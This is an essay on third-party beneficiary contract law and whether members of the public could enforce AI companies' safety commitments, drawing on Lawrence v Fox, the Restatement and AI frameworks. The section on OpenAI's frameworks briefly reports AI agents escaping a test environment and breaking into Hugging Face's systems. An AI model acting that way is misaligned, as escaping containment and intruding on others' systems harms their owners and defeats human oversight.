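# Third-party beneficiaries and the public's standing to enforce AI companies' safety promises

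## Promises, contracts and the people outside them

A third-party beneficiary is someone outside a contract who would gain from its performance, such as the neighbour of a homeowner who pays a builder to repair a shared wall. Judges have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether such a person can sue when the work isn't done, and the disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence. Companies that build advanced AI systems promise safety measures such as tests before release, outside evaluation and protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who copies them run it). They make some of these promises to investors, business partners or governments. The people the measures protect may be nearly everyone, but they are usually not parties to the deal. Whether any of them could enforce such a promise depends first on whether a contract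 exists, and then on who made it with whom.

Most promises are not contracts. Courts in the United States and England look for an agreement: one side must have accepted the other's offer, on terms definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. They also look for consideration, which means that each side must give or promise something in exchange for what it gets. A bare promise of a gift therefore ordinarily has no legal force. Courts also consider whether the parties intended to be legally bound. English courts presume that intent in business dealings. The American rule is looser. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law that binds courts only where they adopt it, the parties need not have thought about legal consequences, but a clear sign that they wanted none can prevent a contract from forming.

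Suppose an AI company promises an investor, in return for funding, not to release any model above a set danger threshold until an outside laboratory has tested it. The company, which makes the promise, is the promisor, and the investor, who receives it, is the promisee. Keeping the promise would benefit the laboratory, which would earn a fee, and the people whom a dangerous model might hurt. Under the old rule of privity, neither the laboratory nor those people could sue to enforce the promise, because only the parties to a contract could sue on it.

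### The loan and the marriage portion

American courts broke with privity early. *Lawrence v. Fox, 1859*, by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, recounts the facts of the leading case. A man named Holly lent Fox $300, saying that he owed Lawrence the same sum and had agreed to repay it the next day. Fox promised Holly that he would pay Lawrence, but never did. Lawrence sued, and a jury in Buffalo awarded him $344.66, the loan with interest.

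Fox's lawyers argued on appeal that Lawrence had no privity with Fox because he had neither received the promise nor given anything in return for it. The Court of Appeals of New York rejected the argument in *Lawrence v Fox*. Judge Hiram Gray relied on a line of New York and Massachusetts decisions for the principle that when one person makes a promise to another for the benefit of a third, the third may sue on it. Fox's lawyers objected that those were trust cases, in which the defendant held property on the plaintiff's behalf, whereas Fox had simply borrowed money from Holly. Gray thought the difference did not matter, because Fox had received full value from Holly in exchange for promising to pay Lawrence, and so had as plain a duty to pay him as a trustee would.

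The decision was less secure than its later fame suggests. Two of the six judges in the majority preferred a different theory, that Holly had acted as Lawrence's agent and so Fox had made his promise to Lawrence. Judge Comstock dissented, pointing out that Holly could have changed his mind at any time and told Fox to pay someone else. He thought it odd to give Lawrence a right in an arrangement that two other people controlled. Gray answered that Lawrence himself had not released Fox. He doubted that Holly could have done so, but did not need to decide the question.

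Comstock also said that his colleagues had misread English law, and that English courts had long since stopped allowing such suits. Two years later, an English case, *Tweddle v Atkinson*, supported his reading. William Guy had orally promised a marriage portion before his daughter's wedding. After the wedding, he and the groom's father, John Tweddle, agreed in writing that each would pay the groom a sum of money, £200 in Guy's case. Under the agreement, the groom could even sue for the money, according to PastPaperHero's *Tweddle v Atkinson (1861) 1 B & S 393*. Guy died without paying, and the groom sued Guy's executor but lost in the Queen's Bench.

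vLex's *Privity of Contract* quotes Mr Justice Wightman's reason that "no stranger to the consideration" can take advantage of a contract, even one made for his benefit. According to the case summary *Tweddle v Atkinson, Executor of Guy, Deceased*, Mr Justice Crompton held that consideration must move from the promisee. The groom had given nothing for Guy's promise, so he could not enforce it. England kept this rule, with exceptions, until Parliament passed the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999.

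Under the English rule of 1861, only the investor in the example could enforce the AI company's promise, even if the contract gave the public a right to sue. *Lawrence* allows a third party to sue, but its facts differ greatly from those of a safety promise. Lawrence was one identifiable man, and Holly already owed him a definite sum. A resident of Ohio who might someday be harmed by a badly tested model has no such prior claim on the investor and is in the same position as everyone else. American courts have since developed a test that separates intended beneficiaries, who may enforce a promise, from incidental beneficiaries, who would gain from it but may not enforce it.

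### Two meanings of "standing"

Lawyers often say that an outsider "lacks standing" to enforce a contract, which can mean either of two things. One is that the outsider has no right of action, meaning no legal entitlement to bring this kind of claim, as with the groom in *Tweddle*. The other is that the court has no power to hear the case. A US federal court may hear a suit, over a contract or anything else, only if the plaintiff shows a concrete injury, caused by the defendant, that the court can redress. This requirement is called constitutional standing. State courts, which hear most contract disputes, set their own standing rules.

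A plaintiff can have a right of action without a concrete injury, or the reverse. Suppose an investor's contract with an AI company entitles a consumer group to enforce the company's promise to test its models, and the company releases an untested model that has not yet hurt anyone. The group has a right of action, but a federal judge may still ask what injury it has suffered. A man who loses his savings in a fraud that the untested model made possible has a concrete enough injury. But if the contract gives him no rights, he cannot sue on it and must find some other legal ground.

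### Who receives the promise

AI companies make safety promises to several audiences. An investor may require one as a condition of funding. A business partner, such as a cloud provider or a firm that builds products on the company's model, may write one into a commercial agreement. A government may obtain one in exchange for a permission or a decision not to sue. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, for example, it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. Each of these promises has a promisee, so it makes sense to ask whether people outside the agreement may enforce it.

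Companies make the promises that the public knows best differently, by publishing them on their websites or announcing them at summits. These promises are addressed to the world in general, and nobody in particular accepts them or gives anything in return. The law of third-party beneficiaries doesn't apply to them because it requires a contract between two parties before a third can have rights under it, and these promises have no second party.

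In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, seven of which joined in July and eight in September. Apple followed in July 2024. The companies undertook, among other things, to have internal and external testers probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights and to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the word "voluntary" in its title and three more times in its opening paragraph. It contains no named promisee, no return promise from the government and no term on enforcement. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulation on the same matters comes into force.

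Even if the government was the promisee because the companies acted at its request, the promises still lack consideration, and their label signals that the companies did not intend to be bound. The wording is another obstacle. Some of it is fairly definite, such as limiting access to weights to staff whose jobs require it, but other parts, such as the undertaking to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", would give a judge very little to apply.

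Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to apply the wording anyway. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

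The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

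These figures measure what companies disclosed, which is an uncertain guide to what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company might have protected its model weights well without saying how, perhaps for good security reasons. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated sound and images, was raised considerably by companies that make no such models and so had nothing to mark. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 83.9%.

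The disagreement between scorers is perhaps the most important figure for a would-be plaintiff. Two researchers working from the same text and documents initially differed on almost a quarter of the judgments, and they attributed much of this to ambiguous wording. A court that could not tell what performance required might well find no contract, even if somebody had given something in return for the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report publicly on what they did. Both changes would make it easier to tell whether a company had kept its word, but the commitments would still lack a promisee.

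### Policies that a company can rewrite

Companies' own safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House text and at first sight seem more enforceable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

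But OpenAI wrote the document alone and keeps control of it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI calls the framework "a living document". It may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Outside testing, the subject of the hypothetical promise to the investor, happens if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and if testers are "available and feasible". Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when the promisor can choose whether to perform, and such a promise does not count as consideration. Much of the framework would be open to that objection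 even if OpenAI had signed it with someone.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is narrower than the older framework and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released externally. Its only commitment on outside experts is that the company "may solicit and obtain" their input. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older framework and notes that it omits the commitment to stop developing a Critical model. In its announcement, however, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remains the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law, and that the newer one applies parts of it to specific regulatory duties.

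Both descriptions can be true, and together they are awkward for the public. The narrower text is the one with legal force, because a company that fails to follow its published framework risks penalties under SB 53, which the state collects. OpenAI also decides what goes into that text, and nobody outside the company has to agree. Its legal department oversees revisions, two boards review the material ones, and the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons within 30 days.

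Events in the summer of 2026 strained the older framework. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and imposed new security controls. It added that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported as rewriting the company's main security document.

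OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had not done so, that it was improvising its safeguards for Astra, and that it had restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI could answer that the controls it announced in August were the safeguards the framework called for. Courts settle disputes like this, about whether a company kept its word, between parties to a contract. But no member of the public could bring this one as a contract claim, because OpenAI did not enter a contract with anyone to follow the framework by publishing it.

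### When a public statement binds

A public statement can occasionally bind its maker without a negotiated agreement. One way is through a unilateral contract, in which the promisor asks for an act and people accept by performing it. The standard example is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in the 1890s. The company had advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its remedy as directed, and had announced a £1,000 bank deposit to prove its sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the remedy, caught influenza and recovered the £100. The closest measure in the White House text is the bounty for reporting flaws in AI systems. A researcher who finds a flaw under a company's published bounty terms has done what the company asked, and may have a contract claim to the reward. A company that pledges to test models before release doesn't ask the public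 to do anything, so no one can accept the pledge by performing an act.

The other way is promissory estoppel, which can make a promise enforceable without consideration when someone has relied on it. Under the Restatement, the promisor must reasonably have expected the promise to lead the promisee or a third person to act or refrain from acting, the promise must actually have done so, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. English courts generally allow the doctrine only as a defence. General pledges fit even the American test poorly. Most people have never read a safety framework and did nothing differently because of one. Those who have read one will have seen that the company reserves the right to change it, so it is hard to call heavy reliance on it reasonable.

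A claim based on a specific assurance would be stronger. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system because the developer has assured it in writing that an outside laboratory tests every new version, and the developer then skips the tests. The hospital relied on a definite statement and could show what it lost as a result. A patient who chose the hospital because of the same assurance might also have an argument, if the developer should have expected patients to rely on it, but a patient who had never heard of the assurance would not.

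## How courts tell intended from incidental beneficiaries

A safety promise in a signed contract avoids most of the problems of a published pledge, but a member of the public who wants to enforce it must still persuade a court that they are an intended beneficiary. American courts use several tests to decide this.

The AI company's promise to its investor to hold back dangerous models until an outside laboratory has tested them can serve as an example clause to show how the courts' tests differ. Suppose the contract does not specify who may enforce the clause, and the company releases such a model without a test. Criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is seriously injured as a result. A laboratory that had expected to run the test loses a $2 million fee. A citizen in another state is unharmed but faces the risk that somebody will misuse the model again. All three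 would have been better off if the company had kept its promise.

### Section 302 of the Restatement

The best-known definition of an intended beneficiary is in section 302 of the Restatement. Prince (1984), in *Perfecting the Third Party Beneficiary Standing Rule Under Section 302*, reprints the text and traces its history through the debates of the American Law Institute, the judges, professors and practising lawyers who write the Restatements. To qualify, an outsider who would gain from a promise must show that a right to performance is "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties". The outsider must also show either that performance would pay money the promisee owes them, or that the circumstances indicate that the promisee intends them to have the benefit of the performance. Anyone else who would gain is an incidental beneficiary and, under section 315, acquires no right against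 either party.

Section 302 begins with the words "unless otherwise agreed", so the promisor and promisee can decide whether an outsider has the right to sue. Commercial contracts often deny that right with an exclusion clause, which says that nobody outside the contract may enforce it. Courts often uphold these clauses, according to *An "App" for Third Party Beneficiaries* (Epstein, Cook and colleagues, 2016).

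The requirement about the parties' intention is mainly for contracts that don't settle whether an outsider may sue, which include nearly all the disputed ones. People negotiating a contract seldom think about who may sue if one side fails to perform, so a judge doesn't have to find that they considered the outsider's rights. On Prince's reading, the judge asks whether a right to sue would fit the terms of the contract and further the parties' goals, as shown by their words and the circumstances. He finds no presumption against outsiders in section 302, although most states had one when he wrote.

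*Lawrence v Fox* fits the debt limb because Fox's payment would have cleared Holly's debt to Lawrence. Life insurance fits the benefit limb. For example, a mother pays an insurer, which promises to pay her son when she dies. The benefit limb also has to cover every other outsider who ought to be able to sue, including anyone a safety promise protects.

Under section 308, the parties need not identify the beneficiary when they make the contract. Prince quotes a 1981 Illinois decision that similarly allows a contract to describe a class of people, provided that a court can tell who belongs to it when performance is due. The company and the investor could not have known which patient the model would hurt, but that alone would not defeat her claim.

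Two of the Restatement's illustrations show who counts as an incidental beneficiary. In one, a landowner hires a builder to put up an expensive building that would raise the value of the neighbour's land. The neighbour cannot sue if the builder defaults. In the other, one person promises to buy another a new car of a particular make. The carmaker cannot sue for the lost sale, even though keeping the promise would require paying for the car. The person who received the promise wanted a car and did not intend to benefit the carmaker.

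### Donees and creditors

The first Restatement, published in 1932, sorted third parties by their relationship to the promisee. A creditor beneficiary was someone to whom the promisee owed, or was thought to owe, a duty that performance would satisfy. A donee beneficiary was someone to whom the promisee wanted to make a gift or give a right against the promisor. Anyone else who would benefit from performance was an incidental beneficiary.

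The classic donee case is *Seaver v. Ransom*, which New York's highest court decided in 1918. Judge Beman's wife wanted to leave something to her niece, Marion Seaver. The judge promised his wife that if she left him her house for his lifetime, he would provide for the niece in his own will. She did so, but he died without changing his will, and the niece recovered $6,000 from his estate. Epstein and colleagues point out that the wife's estate would have recovered nothing if it had sued, because the broken promise caused it no financial loss. If the court had turned the niece away, the judge's estate could have kept the money.

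The labels caused trouble when an outsider was neither a creditor nor someone the promisee meant to give a gift. Building contracts often require a bond, in which a surety company promises to pay the workers and suppliers if the builder doesn't. The promisee may owe these people nothing and not intend a gift. The 1932 text still covered them, but only as "donees", which Judge Robert Braucher, who led the drafting of the new version, thought "entirely inappropriate". Some judges read the word literally. In 1953, a federal appeals court refused to let a company sue a longshoremen's union as a donee beneficiary because the facts ruled out a gift.

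The second Restatement therefore replaced "creditor beneficiary" and "donee beneficiary" with "intended beneficiary". The change should help the public, at least in theory, because an investor who demands safety tests owes the public no money and would rarely describe the tests as a gift. But the two alternatives in section 302 resemble the old categories, and many courts still use the old names.

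### Whose intention, and to do what

At the institute's meeting in 1967, Judge Ervin Fulop of New Jersey pointed out a problem with the new label. The parties may intend someone to gain from a contract without intending that person to be able to sue on it. Under section 302, such a person is an incidental beneficiary, even though the parties meant him to benefit. Members suggested "designated beneficiary" and "protected beneficiary" instead. Two years later, Braucher reported that the search for a better term had failed. Prince thinks "protected" would have been better because it would have signalled a clean break with the old tests.

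Section 302 also refers to the intention of "the parties" in one place and the promisee's intention alone in another. This could matter for the example clause, because the investor may want the tests in order to protect the public, while the company agrees to them only to get the money.

Epstein and colleagues surveyed state and federal decisions from 2010 to the start of 2016 and found no majority rule on whose intention counts or what that person must intend. Some courts looked to the promisee's intention, some to the promisor's and some to both. In a Nevada case, the court required an intention to benefit the outsider and foreseeable reliance. It let a man sue a drug rehabilitation centre that his mother had hired to treat him. Courts applying Connecticut law asked whether the promisor was to assume a direct obligation to the outsider. In an Arizona case, the court went further and required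 the parties to recognise the outsider as "the primary party in interest". The injured patient might satisfy a court that asked only whether the clause was meant to protect people like her, but she could hardly show that she, rather than the investor, was the primary party in interest in a funding agreement.

Prince proposes keeping section 302 but deciding doubtful cases by how directly the benefit reaches the outsider. If the promisor is to perform for the outsider directly, as when a surety promises to pay workers rather than reimburse the builder, the outsider can normally sue. An outsider can also sue if the benefit itself is direct, or if providing it was an obvious purpose of the contract. But an outsider whose gain merely follows from a more immediate gain to the promisee cannot sue.

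In one of Prince's examples, which is close to a safety promise, an employer hires a security firm to guard its premises. Prince argues that the employees benefit directly, because the guards protect them from robbery and violence, and that the employer benefits partly because they do, since it avoids the cost of injuries to its staff. The investor likewise gains from safety tests partly because people a model hasn't hurt don't sue the company. But the guards protect a known workforce at one address, whereas the tests protect anyone a model might affect. It is hard to say how "direct" a benefit is when it consists of an unknown person not being harmed.

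Epstein and colleagues would drop the intent test. They argue that recognising an outsider's right mainly exposes the promisor to another plaintiff, and sometimes to larger damages, so a court should ask whether the parties had reason to know of that possibility when they signed. This would be fairer to promisors, but it may not help the public much. The company surely knew that a dangerous model could hurt people, but asking whether it had reason to expect those people to sue on its contract with an investor is almost the same as asking whether they can sue, which the test was supposed to settle.

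### The employee and the payroll company

Melvin Eisenberg, an American contracts scholar, proposed a different test in 1992. He also thought "intent" was ambiguous, and noted that parties usually focus on performance rather than remedies. He would therefore ask whether letting the outsider sue would help achieve the parties' "performance objectives", meaning the aims of the enterprise that the contract embodies. California's highest court later made a similar inquiry part of its own test in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, in an opinion by Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2019).

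Sharmalee Goonewardene worked for Altour, a travel company, from 2005 to 2012. She said that Altour had underpaid her and dismissed her when she complained. ADP, a payroll company, calculated Altour's wages and prepared its pay statements under an unwritten contract. Goonewardene sued both companies. The trial court dismissed her claims against ADP, but an appeals court allowed her to claim as a creditor beneficiary under that contract, on the theory that ADP had taken over Altour's duty to pay its staff correctly.

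The Supreme Court of California disagreed. ADP had not promised to pay the wages out of its own funds, as Fox had promised to pay Holly's debt. It had only agreed to work out what Altour owed and to prepare the paycheques. To sue ADP on the contract, Goonewardene therefore had to meet three requirements that the court drew from its earlier decisions:

- The outsider would in fact benefit from the contract.
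- Providing that benefit was "a motivating purpose" of the parties. It is not enough that they knew a benefit might follow.
- A suit by the outsider would be consistent with the objectives of the contract and the parties' reasonable expectations. They need not have thought about such a suit when they signed.

The court assumed that employees generally benefit when their employer hires a payroll company, but held that employers usually do so to save money and effort and to avoid penalties, not to benefit employees. Where wage law is unclear, an employer would even expect the payroll company to keep the employer's interests in mind.

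A suit would also have been inconsistent with the parties' objectives and expectations. Altour could sue ADP if ADP's mistakes made Altour liable, and employees could already recover all their unpaid wages from Altour. If employees could also sue ADP, it would have to defend itself in many wage disputes and would charge its clients more. Cantil-Sakauye contrasted this with *Lucas v. Hamm*, a 1961 case in which people who had lost an inheritance sued the lawyer who had drafted the will. The client was dead, so nobody else could hold the lawyer to his promise.

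If the argument about cost were enough on its own, outsiders would rarely win, because almost any promisor would rather face fewer plaintiffs and almost any promisee would rather not pay for the extra risk. The contrast with *Lucas* suggests that the argument is strongest when somebody else can enforce the promise and the outsider has another remedy. Both conditions held for Goonewardene, but neither is certain to hold for someone injured by an AI model.

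### Delaware and New York

Business contracts often choose Delaware or New York law, regardless of where the parties are based. Both states' tests are harder for the public to meet than section 302's.

Delaware Litigation's *Chancellor X's Out Twitter Investor's Claim* (2023) describes the three-part Delaware test that the state's Court of Chancery applied in *Crispo v. Musk*, a case about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The contracting parties must have intended the outsider to benefit, they must have intended the benefit as a gift or to satisfy an existing obligation, and the intent to benefit the outsider must have been a material part of their purpose in making the contract. Delaware thus still requires the outsider to be a donee or creditor beneficiary, so an outsider who is neither may lose even if the parties did mean to help.

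Delaware law also makes it hard for an outsider to rely on one party's private motives. Morris James' *Superior Court Finds that Both Parties to a Contract Must Contractually State* describes a 2005 case, *Street Search Partners v. Ricon*, in which an outsider could not sue because only one party wanted it to benefit. Courts look for the necessary intention in the contract's language. According to 600 Camp's *You Doth Not Be, a 3PB* (2026), a federal appeals court applied Delaware's test in February 2026 and held that the law firm Dentons was not a third-party beneficiary of a contract that identified neither it nor its predecessor.

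People outside a contract sometimes gain standing to enforce it. McDermott's *Delaware Opens the Door to Third-Party Beneficiaries* recounts a dispute over News12, a group of local television channels. Altice had promised in a merger agreement to run the channels according to their existing business plan. When it laid off staff, members of the Dolan family sued to make it keep the promise, and the Court of Chancery found that they had standing as third-party beneficiaries. The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a promise about how a company will conduct its business. But unlike the general public, the Dolans were a few identifiable people with a particular interest in the channels.

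In New York, an outsider can enforce a contract only if it is valid and the parties intended it to benefit the outsider. The benefit must also be immediate enough to indicate that the parties assumed a duty to compensate the outsider if it is lost. Epstein and colleagues illustrate the test with a 2012 case. The owners of a house hired a general contractor, which hired a roofer called Isaacs, whose helper did the job badly. The owners could sue Isaacs on his contract with the general contractor. The court said the promisee's intention was decisive, but it also found it "almost inconceivable" that Isaacs did not know whom the work would benefit.

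The New York test comes from a 1983 decision, *Burns Jackson Miller Summit & Spitzer v. Lindner*, whose facts are closer to the example clause. Transit workers' unions broke a promise to the transit authority not to strike, and businesses that lost money sued them. The businesses lost because, as Prince summarises the ruling, the unions had not assumed any direct liability to those whom an illegal strike might harm. As in the example clause, the unions promised not to do something, and the promise protected a whole population. But the transit authority was a public body, and courts are stricter about government contracts, so the ruling may count for less when the promisee is a private investor.

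### The patient, the laboratory and the citizen

The laboratory has the weakest claim. The example clause requires the company to hold back the model until a test has taken place, but not to commission the test. If the company had shelved the model, it would have kept its promise and the laboratory would have earned nothing. Even if the clause had named the laboratory, the laboratory would resemble the carmaker in the Restatement's illustration, since the investor wanted reliable results and the fee was merely the cost of getting them. The claim would therefore fail under section 302 and in California. It is also weak in Delaware, because the investor neither owed the laboratory anything nor wished to make it a gift, and in New York, because nothing in the clause suggests a duty to compensate it for the lost fee.

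The patient's claim depends on why the investor wanted the tests. If the investor was only protecting its money from scandals and lawsuits, any benefit to her is incidental under section 302, and her claim fails California's requirement of a motivating purpose. But a clause about dangerous models is probably meant partly to protect the people they could harm, and in California that need only be one of the parties' motivating purposes. She would also need evidence that a test would have helped her, because the clause does not require the model to pass, and the company could have released it despite an alarming report.

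The hardest part of her case in California would be showing that her suit fits the parties' objectives and expectations. The company would argue that the investor can enforce the clause, as Altour could enforce its contract with ADP, and that suits by everyone the model hurts could use up the money the investor put in. She could answer that the investor is a poor substitute because it did not suffer her injury and suing would damage a company it partly owns. She could add that, unlike Goonewardene, she has no employer who must pay her in full, and that the criminals may be impossible to find. A judge could accept her answer, but the company seems more likely to win because few businesses would expect a testing clause to make them liable to strangers for unlimited damages.

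She would probably lose in Delaware and New York. Under Delaware law, she would have to show that both parties regarded the public's safety as a gift, and as a material part of a contract that is mostly about money. The clause does not mention her or any group she belongs to. In New York, the company could rely on *Burns Jackson* to argue that a promise not to release a model does not include a promise to compensate its victims, just as a promise not to strike does not include a promise to compensate stranded businesses.

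The citizen is in the position the patient was in before the attack. If the parties meant to protect the public, they meant to protect both of them, and section 308 does not require the contract to name them. But the citizen has no loss to claim for, which is a serious problem under a New York test built around compensation. He would instead want a court to order the model withdrawn until a laboratory has tested it, which would serve the clause's purpose better than damages would. However, the investor can ask for the same order, and a court that let the citizen sue would have to let every other resident of the country sue. The citizen would very likely lose under all four tests, and a federal court would also ask whether exposure to a risk is a concrete enough injury for constitutional standing.

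### Changing one fact at a time

The laboratory would have a much stronger claim if the investor had already hired it and owed it the $2 million, and the company promised the investor that it would pay that debt. The laboratory would then be in Lawrence's position. It would fit the debt limb of section 302 and meet Delaware's requirement of an existing obligation, and it should win in California and New York as well. Its claim is less certain if the company promises to pay it for a future test and the investor owes it nothing. Under Prince, direct payment would usually be sufficient, but the company could still compare the laboratory to the carmaker.

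The patient could have a stronger case if the investor were a charitable foundation and the contract stated that it was investing to protect the public from dangerous AI. Those facts would do much to satisfy the benefit requirement of section 302 and California's requirement of a motivating purpose. They would even give her an argument in Delaware that the parties intended a gift and that it was material. But a foundation may want to protect people without wanting them to sue, so she would still have to show that her suit fitted the parties' expectations.

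The company could estimate its exposure, and perhaps insure against it, if the clause protected a narrower class of beneficiaries, such as the patients of twelve hospitals that were to try out the model. Those patients would resemble the employees in Prince's security-guard example. The contract would also identify them as a group, whereas Dentons could not show that the contract in its case identified it in this way.

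In New York, the most useful change would be a promise to compensate anyone whom an untested model injures. The company would then have a duty to compensate, which the transit unions had never assumed. Everywhere else, the promise would be strong evidence that the company intended to benefit those people. It would help the patient but not the citizen, who has no injury.

In California, the investor's lifespan could also matter. Suppose the investor is a fund that must close in 2028, while the company's promise runs until 2035. If nobody takes over the fund's rights, nobody will be able to enforce the promise for those seven years unless outsiders can sue. That brings the case closer to *Lucas v. Hamm*, where the client's death left the heirs as the only possible plaintiffs.

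The citizen needs more help than the patient. The best single change for him would be a term allowing any member of the public to seek a court order against an untested release, but not damages. Such suits would require little of the company beyond paying legal fees and doing what it had already promised, so the objection about ruinous liability would be much weaker.

An exclusion clause would usually defeat all of these claims, even the laboratory's claim to its $2 million. But a specific promise to pay a named outsider can sometimes prevail over a general exclusion. In a Connecticut case that Epstein and colleagues describe, a bank hired couriers to carry cash to its machines, and the couriers' employees stole more than $5 million. The court allowed the bank's claim against the couriers' insurer because the policy entitled the bank to direct payment, even though another term disclaimed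 any rights for someone in the bank's position. The example clause does not promise payment to any named outsider.

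## Safety promises to investors and business partners

An investor or business partner that asks an AI company for a safety promise usually wants to protect itself, so any benefit to strangers is likely to be incidental. A firm that builds products on a model, for example, fears complaints from its own customers. Lawyers also tend to draft the promise around their client's needs. They may write it as a right to stop funding or end the contract if something goes wrong, which does not oblige the company to protect anyone.

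The promisee may also have strong reasons not to enforce a safety term. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion in revenue for Microsoft in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. A partner in that position can press for safety in private, but it would lose a great deal from a lawsuit that kept a model off the market. In California, this conflict of interest would support the injured patient's argument that the promisee is a poor substitute for her in enforcing the term.

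Secrecy is another obstacle. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a 36-page contract in 2019 that became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Outsiders ordinarily have to describe the promise in their complaint before a court will make the defendant hand over documents, and federal judges disregard conclusions unsupported by facts. Someone injured by an AI model may therefore never learn that a relevant promise existed. Secrecy can also weaken the claim itself, because the parties can hardly have expected outsiders to enforce a term they kept secret. But companies often keep a whole deal confidential to hide its prices, so confidentiality is weak evidence of what they intended for any one term.

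### How exclusion clauses work

A typical exclusion clause provides that the agreement is only for the benefit of the parties and their successors and gives no one else a right or remedy. It usually appears near the end of a contract, among the standard terms on notices and governing law, and lawyers copy it from one deal to the next. Google's general terms of service include a plain-language version, which provides that the terms create no legal rights for other people, even if those people benefit from them.

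Section 302 allows a clause that excludes third-party rights. Under England's 1999 Act, an outsider whom the contract names or describes can generally enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend this. An exclusion clause is the simplest way to show that, so English lawyers have reason to include one.

An exclusion clause leaves the promise intact, so the investor could still enforce the example clause. It also does not normally prevent a stranger from suing on grounds other than the contract, such as negligence. Some exclusion clauses list exceptions. A merger agreement, for instance, often allows the former directors of the acquired company to enforce a promise to cover their legal costs. Such a list weakens the case of any outsider who is not on it, because a judge will probably infer that the parties considered which outsiders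 should be able to sue and left the rest out on purpose.

Sometimes a contract excludes all outsiders in one place and plainly promises them something in another. A California appeals court faced this conflict in *Prouty v. Gores Technology Group* (2004). Gores had bought VeriFone from Hewlett-Packard under an agreement with an exclusion clause. A later amendment set severance terms for VeriFone employees who lost their jobs after the sale. When some of them sued, the court let them enforce the amendment because a specific term prevails over a general one that contradicts it. Similar reasoning helped the bank in the Connecticut courier case.

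The principle is less useful to someone who relies on a safety promise. Severance terms are for particular employees, and it would be odd to promise them money they could not claim. But a promise to test a model is consistent with a clause that lets only the investor enforce it. Even a statement that the tests are "for the protection of the public" might not conflict with that clause, since a court could read it as explaining why the investor wanted the tests. A promise to compensate anyone injured by an untested model would conflict with the clause much more directly.

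### Doe v. Wal-Mart

The closest precedent is *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (Gould, 2009), a clothing-trade case decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Factory workers sued Wal-Mart, relying on a code of conduct in its contracts with their employers. The code, which Wal-Mart developed in 1992 and called "Standards for Suppliers", required foreign suppliers to follow local law and industry standards on matters such as pay, working hours and child labour.

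A paragraph headed "Right of Inspection" stated that Wal-Mart or a firm it chose "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection of production facilities", to implement and monitor the standards. A supplier that broke the standards or refused an inspection could lose its orders.

Workers from China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued in Los Angeles on September 13, 2005, as Kenny recounts in *Code or Contract*. They alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often violated the standards and did too little about it. They said that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that inspectors were pressured to write favourable reports about factories that did not comply. They also said Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the rules. The case moved to a federal court, which dismissed it before trial, so on appeal the Ninth Circuit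 took the allegations as true and considered only whether they amounted to a legal claim.

The workers mainly argued that Wal-Mart had promised the suppliers to monitor them, and that the workers were intended beneficiaries of this promise. Gould held that Wal-Mart had made no such promise and had only reserved a right to inspect. He pointed to the paragraph's heading and to its place in a document that set standards for suppliers. The paragraph also listed penalties for a supplier that failed to comply, but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. As beneficiaries, the workers could have no greater rights than the suppliers, who had no right to be inspected.

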